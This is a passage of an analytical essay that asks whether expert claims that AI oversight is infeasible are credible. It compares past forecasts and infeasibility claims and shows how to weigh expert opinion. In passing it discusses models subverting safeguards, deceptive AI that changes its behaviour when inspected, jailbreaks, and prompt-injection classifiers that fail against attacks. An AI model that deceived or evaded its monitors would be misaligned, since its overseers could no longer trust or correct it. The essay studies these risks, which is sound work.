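Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of innovations. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive on time. That would make them hugely overconfident, but their wording is ambiguous. The study tests only whether the innovations arrived on time, so it doesn't show that those that missed their deadlines, such as human hibernation, are impossible.

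Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. The margin for error was 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. These are the results for the methods with more than ten forecasts:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
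|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The expert forecasts succeeded slightly less often than the 21% Mullins estimated for random guesses, though the difference could be due to chance. The data therefore do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method was better than guessing, at least for expert forecasts. Nearly all of these forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, so their low success rate may have more to do with that study than with experts in general.

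Many of the things the experts predicted never arrived. Only 19 of their forecasts in the final analysis had come true at any time, and these did so about six years earlier than predicted, on average.

Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as forecasts for ten years, but Mullins's rule allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), an earlier study of technology alone, found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate.

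Mullins's study, like Albright's, mostly tests whether predicted events happened and when. It contains no count of "never" claims, but it is relevant to claims with a deadline. Someone who says that a method of oversight won't be ready by 2030 is disputing the kind of forecast that Mullins checked, and most of those forecasts failed. Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for bold predictions, 7%. Caplan got 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of bad bets.

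Predictions that a new technology will arrive are sometimes right. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* looked at predictions from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020, and expert assessors gave them an average accuracy of 0.76 out of 1. However, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that a search for systematic studies of this kind found only a few, all with serious limitations.

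### Forecasts about AI

Research on AI forecasts has also mainly concerned dates. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. More than a third put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of when that was. They also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and many readers took this as a sign that the experts had no special knowledge.

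That second finding was a mistake. In 2016, the research project AI Impacts discovered that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their data don't cover "never" claims, and most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so the study can't show how accurate the experts were.

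Surveys suggest that researchers' dates for AI milestones are not very stable and should carry wide error bars. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers with one from 2016. The date by which AI had an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller became earlier, moving from 2059 to 2034. But the researchers' combined date for high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that does every job better and more cheaply than people, became later, moving from 2062 to 2076.

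A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), came closest to asking about infeasibility. In it, 912 respondents rated how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice. "True reasons" meant that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a 10–40% chance, and only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not.

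The researchers were more hopeful about 2043. The median respondent gave an "even chance", or 40–60%, that at least some leading systems could by then be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The extra 15 years may not explain all of the difference, since "some" systems is an easier standard than "typical" ones. The median respondent doubted that the goal was near but did not call it unreachable.

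The 2028 question is not yet due, and scoring it may be hard. It includes a goal and a date but doesn't specify how often the explanations must be right. In Anthropic's experiment with hints, for example, models revealed the true reason only some of the time. It also doesn't specify whether developer-only tools would count. Even a clear result would be little evidence of how accurate the forecasters are, because a probability of 10–40% is compatible with both outcomes. Researchers would need many such questions to find out whether things that AI experts call unlikely happen about as often as they expect.

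### Capabilities that came early

Recent forecasters have mostly been too cautious about what AI systems can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The experts gave AI about a 9% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

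UK AISI has repeatedly had to revise its estimate of how fast AI cyber capabilities are advancing. It measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

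Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. Suppose a safety team had wanted a new safeguard in place before models could handle eight-hour tasks, which are 30 times as long. That increase takes about 4.9 doublings, so the team would have had 39 months at the November rate or 23 months at the February rate. It would actually have had less than eight months, because by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of UK AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

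Six tasks is a small sample, and UK AISI says it is unclear whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend. But UK AISI's forecast about monitoring also underestimated how fast some things would change.

Errors like these matter for any claim that oversight will not be ready in time, because the claim depends on both when oversight will be ready and when it will be needed. If a method of oversight is equally likely to be ready in any of the ten years from 2027 to 2036, and people will need it by the end of 2034, it has an 80% chance of being ready in time. If dangerous capabilities arrive four years early, at the end of 2030, the chance falls to 40%, even if the oversight research goes as planned. A sceptic could therefore be right that oversight will be late but wrong about how hard the problem is.

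The same capabilities could also speed up the research. If AI halved the wait for the method, so that it was equally likely to be ready in any year from 2027 to 2031, the chance of having it by the end of 2030 would be back to 80%. The work that AI agents already do on neurons and proofs favours the optimists, but people still have to decide whether a new safeguard works well enough to trust, and AI may not speed that up as much. The balance of these effects matters for whether the method will be ready in time. Rapid progress gives much less support to the claim that oversight will never work, because it also brings better researchers to the problem.

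## Comparing the cases and weighing a new claim

Thirteen infeasibility claims, made between 1934 and 2026, are definite enough to compare. The last column of the table gives the time from each claim to its refutation or, if the claim still stands, its age in December 2026.

| Claim | Goal denied | Sense of "infeasible" | Reason given | Does the target hide? | Outcome | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
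| Bethe and Peierls, 1934 | Observing neutrinos | No practical method | Neutrinos almost never react | No | Refuted | 22 years |
| Romney and others, 1959 | Policing a ban on underground tests of about 5 kilotons | Not reliable enough | Too many earthquakes look like explosions | Yes | Refuted | About 10 years |
| De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | Proving real programs correct | No practical method | Nobody would read the proofs | No | Refuted | About 30 years |
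| Cohen, 1984 | Detecting viruses without error | Proved impossible | A virus can contradict its detector | Yes | Holds | Permanent |
| Parnas, 1985 | Knowing before a war that a missile shield's software works | Not reliable enough | No realistic test | Yes | Held so far | 41 years |
| Haroche and Raimond, 1996 | Large quantum calculations | No practical method in the foreseeable future | Error correction would add errors | No | Reason refuted, goal not yet reached | 28 years |
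| Test-ban opponents, 1999 | Verifying a ban on nuclear tests of every size | Not reliable enough | The smallest tests give too weak a signal | Yes | Held so far | 27 years |
| National Research Council, 2003 | Finding spies by polygraph screening | Not reliable enough | Spies are rare and errors are common | Yes | Held so far | 23 years |
| Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021 | Judging without error whether any program is harmful | Proved impossible | The halting problem | Possibly | Holds | Permanent |
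| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Learning in time to supervise systems smarter than people | Too late | People cannot judge such systems' plans | Yes | Held so far | 4 years |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025 | Reverse-engineering models from their neurons | No practical method | Models are too large and complex | No | Held so far | 19 months |
| Nanda, 2025 | Highly reliable detection of deception in superintelligence | Not reliable enough | Imperfect tools and no ground truth | Yes | Held so far | 19 months |
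| UK AISI, 2026 | Keeping current oversight intact without new effort | Not reliable enough | Oversight can degrade in many ways | Sometimes | Held so far | 7 months |

The four unproved claims about AI are all less than five years old, and each of the refuted claims stood for at least about ten years. Bethe and Peierls's claim, which was later refuted, would also have been rated "held so far" in 1938. The AI sceptics' record is therefore about what we would expect whether they are right or wrong.

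That leaves seven older claims that nobody has proved. Three have held and four have failed, if we include Haroche and Raimond's, whose reasoning was wrong.

Claims that perfection is impossible hold almost automatically. Cohen and Alfonseca proved theirs as theorems, and opponents of the test ban only needed some explosion to be too small to detect. Claims that a method will never be useful have a mixed record. Four of them failed, but Parnas and the National Research Council, who also denied that a tool would be good enough to use, have not been refuted.

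Calculations of infeasibility sometimes fail because they assume, without saying so, that only certain methods are available. Bethe and Peierls used the neutrino sources of 1934, and De Millo and colleagues assumed that a person would have to read a proof. But Romney's estimate failed mainly because its numbers were wrong, and Haroche and Raimond stated their assumption that correction would add errors. A calculation is much harder to overturn if its assumptions favor feasibility than if it assumes today's tools. This may be why the polygraph calculation has held up, since the reviewers assumed a better polygraph than the real one and still found that it would fail.

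The quality of feedback matches the outcomes best. Physicists, compiler writers and quantum engineers could repeat their tests as often as they liked, and seismologists eventually had plenty of explosions to study. But nobody could rehearse a nuclear war, and the polygraph's reviewers found no studies of tests on alleged spies. Part of this pattern may be an illusion, though, because feedback helps people show that a method works as well as improve it. Without feedback, a claim of infeasibility may survive only because nobody can test it.

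Whether the target hides also matters, though the evidence for this is weaker. All three older claims about targets that don't hide failed. Of the three that said a method would not be useful against an opponent, one failed and two have held.

Six cases are far too few to establish either pattern. If feedback made no difference, it would still match the outcomes this closely by chance one time in 15. For hiding, the probability is one in five. The cases are also hand-picked, mostly from those memorable enough to be written about, and anyone who sorts them already knows how they ended.

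### Six steps for a new claim

A reader who comes across a new claim can do better than look for the most similar row in the table:

1. Restate the claim with a goal, a level of reliability and a deadline.
2. Name the barrier that the expert thinks stands in the way.
3. Ask what would remove the barrier or get around it.
4. Check whether the expert's knowledge covers the barrier itself or only present methods.
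5. Look for incentives on both sides.
6. Score the optimists by the same rules.

In November 2026 Großmann argued that nobody can solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The heading of one part of the argument, "Monitoring Cannot Reliably Detect Harm", includes no number or date. A testable version might be that by the end of 2030, no monitor will catch 99% of the harmful actions that coding agents attempt while raising false alarms on fewer than one in 1,000 harmless ones. Großmann might reject this version, because the paper accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. In that case, a company could agree with the paper and still keep monitoring its coding agents.

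Some of the barriers Großmann describes are more relevant to the 2030 version than others. The theorem about harm rules out a perfect check but not one that catches 99%. Another proof shows that someone could build a language model for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but this matters less for monitors that also see what an agent does. The experimental evidence is more relevant. For example, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that classifiers for prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads) did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate context, though this is evidence only about the classifiers of 2026.

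No discovery can overturn a theorem, but people can often work around the limit it sets, as a bank does when it refuses payments above a certain amount. A developer could compensate for weak classifiers by restricting what agents may do. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that fixed rules either let attacks through or block legitimate requests.

Sceptics sometimes name a possible remedy themselves. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda raises the possibility of having AI systems that are not yet superintelligent do much of the research or monitoring. Readers can watch for progress on such remedies without waiting for experts to change their minds.

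An expert may not know about such remedies. Bethe and Peierls understood the neutrino's cross-section but could not have known about reactors. Interpretability researchers know what their tools miss, but whether better tools will exist in 2030 depends on future research. Hyperdimensional reports that Chris Olah, a founder of the field, once said that much of the neural network universe might be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Cammarata was also pessimistic until better tools changed his mind.

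Optimists can also lack the relevant knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't show who is right, because worry may lead people to study safety. But being good at building models doesn't necessarily make someone a good judge of whether people can supervise them.

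Both sides have incentives. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, an approach they use in their own work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage". In 1999, Friedberg and colleagues found that studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when non-profit organisations paid for them and 5% of the time when drug companies did. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs they already have reason to believe in. An expert's incentive is a reason to check their argument, and to give their opinion less weight if they offer no argument for it.

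It also helps to know who could have blocked publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove parts of it. They report that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. This is reassuring about their review, but readers might never hear of a more critical one that a company vetoed.

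Optimists should give dates and numbers too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a good example. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building its own method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. By January 2027, the method was supposed to match everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and reported in October that it had. This counts as a successful forecast, although Anthropic judged the result itself and already had a technical path in mind when it chose the goal. A fair score would also include the goals it has changed or not yet reached.

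OpenAI is letting outsiders test one of its optimistic claims, that people could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company examining this and three related claims. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

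### What one expert's opinion is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that no monitor will meet the 2030 standard, and an expert then says that meeting it is infeasible. How much this should change the reader's mind depends on how often experts make such claims when they are true and how often they make them when they are false.

Purely for illustration, suppose an expert would call the standard infeasible with probability 0.8 if no method is going to meet it, and with probability 0.5 if one is. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the probability that no method will meet the standard rises to

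(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

The change is modest because these imaginary experts often call things infeasible that turn out to be possible. The likelihood ratio of about 2.8 for Tetlock's experts would have raised the probability to 74%.

Each further independent statement multiplies the odds by 1.6. After five statements, the odds are 1.6^5 to 1, or about 10.5 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

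### When experts share their evidence

Five statements have this effect only if the experts' mistakes are independent. AI experts read many of the same papers and try many of the same tools. If all five based their opinion on one disappointing paper, and anyone who read that paper would have drawn the same conclusion, their statements provide no more evidence than one, and the reader's estimate should stay at 62%.

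Later experts usually add a little evidence. Suppose each of the other four agrees with the earlier experts 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, so all five experts raise the probability to about 67%.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for experts who give numerical estimates. If J equally accurate experts make errors that have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth as much as n independent experts, where

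n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

INSEAD Knowledge reports that managers' sales forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. If their errors were equally correlated, five managers would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7. The figure for AI experts may be quite different, since *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that expert agreement varies a good deal between fields.

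Experts can't solve this problem just by thinking for themselves. Lahno shows in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* that a majority of equally competent experts who judge independently may still not be authoritative if they all use the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, they can all be wrong together.

Many philosophers go further and hold that an opinion adds nothing if it depends entirely on someone else's. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this is not true in general. One reason to agree is that people choose whom to follow. If someone who is good at judging researchers trusts the sceptic over the optimist, that is some evidence for the sceptic's view.

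Counting separate pieces of evidence is therefore more useful than counting experts. To support the worry that models are becoming harder to monitor, Lindsey cites OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's discovery that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These findings come from different companies and models, so together they are stronger evidence than two experts' opinions about either model.

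### Believing a claim and acting on it

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend assuming that mechanistic interpretability will not succeed, and spending less on it. A reader could accept the assumption and still reject the advice to spend less.

A research programme can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. Suppose a programme costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of producing a method worth 20 units that nobody would otherwise find. A pessimist who predicts failure is 90% likely to be right, but the expected benefit is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, twice the cost. To argue against funding it, the pessimist would have to show that its chance of success is below 5% or that the money would do more good elsewhere. If there was money for only one programme, and a rival had a 30% chance of the same benefit for the same cost, the rival should get it. Hendrycks and Hiscott make roughly this argument, which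 requires evidence about representation engineering as well as interpretability.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter warn that overconfidence can lead people to underestimate the value of information. In this example, a pessimist who thought the chance of success was 2%, when the evidence supported 10%, would turn down a good investment.

Now suppose the pessimist is probably wrong and the method has an 80% chance of working. A developer could gain 5 units by dropping its other safeguards and relying on the method alone, but if the method failed, it would lose 100 units in the resulting disaster. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100, or 20 units, four times the gain. Relying on the method alone would make sense only if its chance of failure were below 5%.

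With these made-up costs, the developer should fund the research and keep its other safeguards whenever the method's chance of success is between 5% and 95%. That chance was 38% after one expert's sceptical statement and 9% after five independent ones, so both decisions are the same in either case. Real costs are much harder to estimate, especially the cost of a disaster, but funding research will usually require a far lower chance of success than relying on the result.

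Some sceptics reason in a similar way. Nanda thinks interpretability would be worth funding even if it never made superintelligence safer, as long as it helped with the powerful systems that come before it. Nanda sees three options for superintelligence itself: not creating it, relying on automated researchers to find better safeguards, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards and hoping for the best. Großmann calls alignment unsolvable but still considers it an important form of risk control, and wants political and institutional measures to complement it.

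### Do comparisons with other fields mislead?

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still object that we can learn little about AI from neutrinos, compilers and bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy and society. Seismologists monitoring a test ban have to recognise one kind of event, but people overseeing AI have to recognise theft, sabotage, deception and harms nobody has thought of yet.

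*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly, but it uses nuclear arms control partly because it has the most extensive record of hostile superpowers finding ways to verify agreements when the stakes were high. That makes the nuclear record worth studying, but it isn't a good reason to expect the same result with AI.

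The best reply to the objection is that old cases can help us test arguments even if they can't predict outcomes. For example, the argument that descriptions of 300,000 neurons would be useless because nobody could read them all repeats the one De Millo and colleagues made about long proofs, and it has the same weakness. But only research on neural networks can show whether the descriptions would explain enough.

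The objection that AI is too unusual for any comparison to help also applies to comparisons that experts on both sides make. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, and Amodei compares interpretability to MRI scans. If the objection were right, a reader would have to set these aside too, which would be a reason for uncertainty rather than for confidence that oversight will fail.

Comparisons are most useful when we can say which feature they depend on and check whether AI shares it. Hyperdimensional points out that for a long time people knew that steam engines worked without knowing how, which might suggest that people can manage AI without understanding it. The comparison is reasonable for AI systems that make ordinary mistakes, since engineers could learn from burst boilers. It is much less reasonable for a system that deliberately hides what it is doing, because boilers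 could not detect an inspection and change their behavior.
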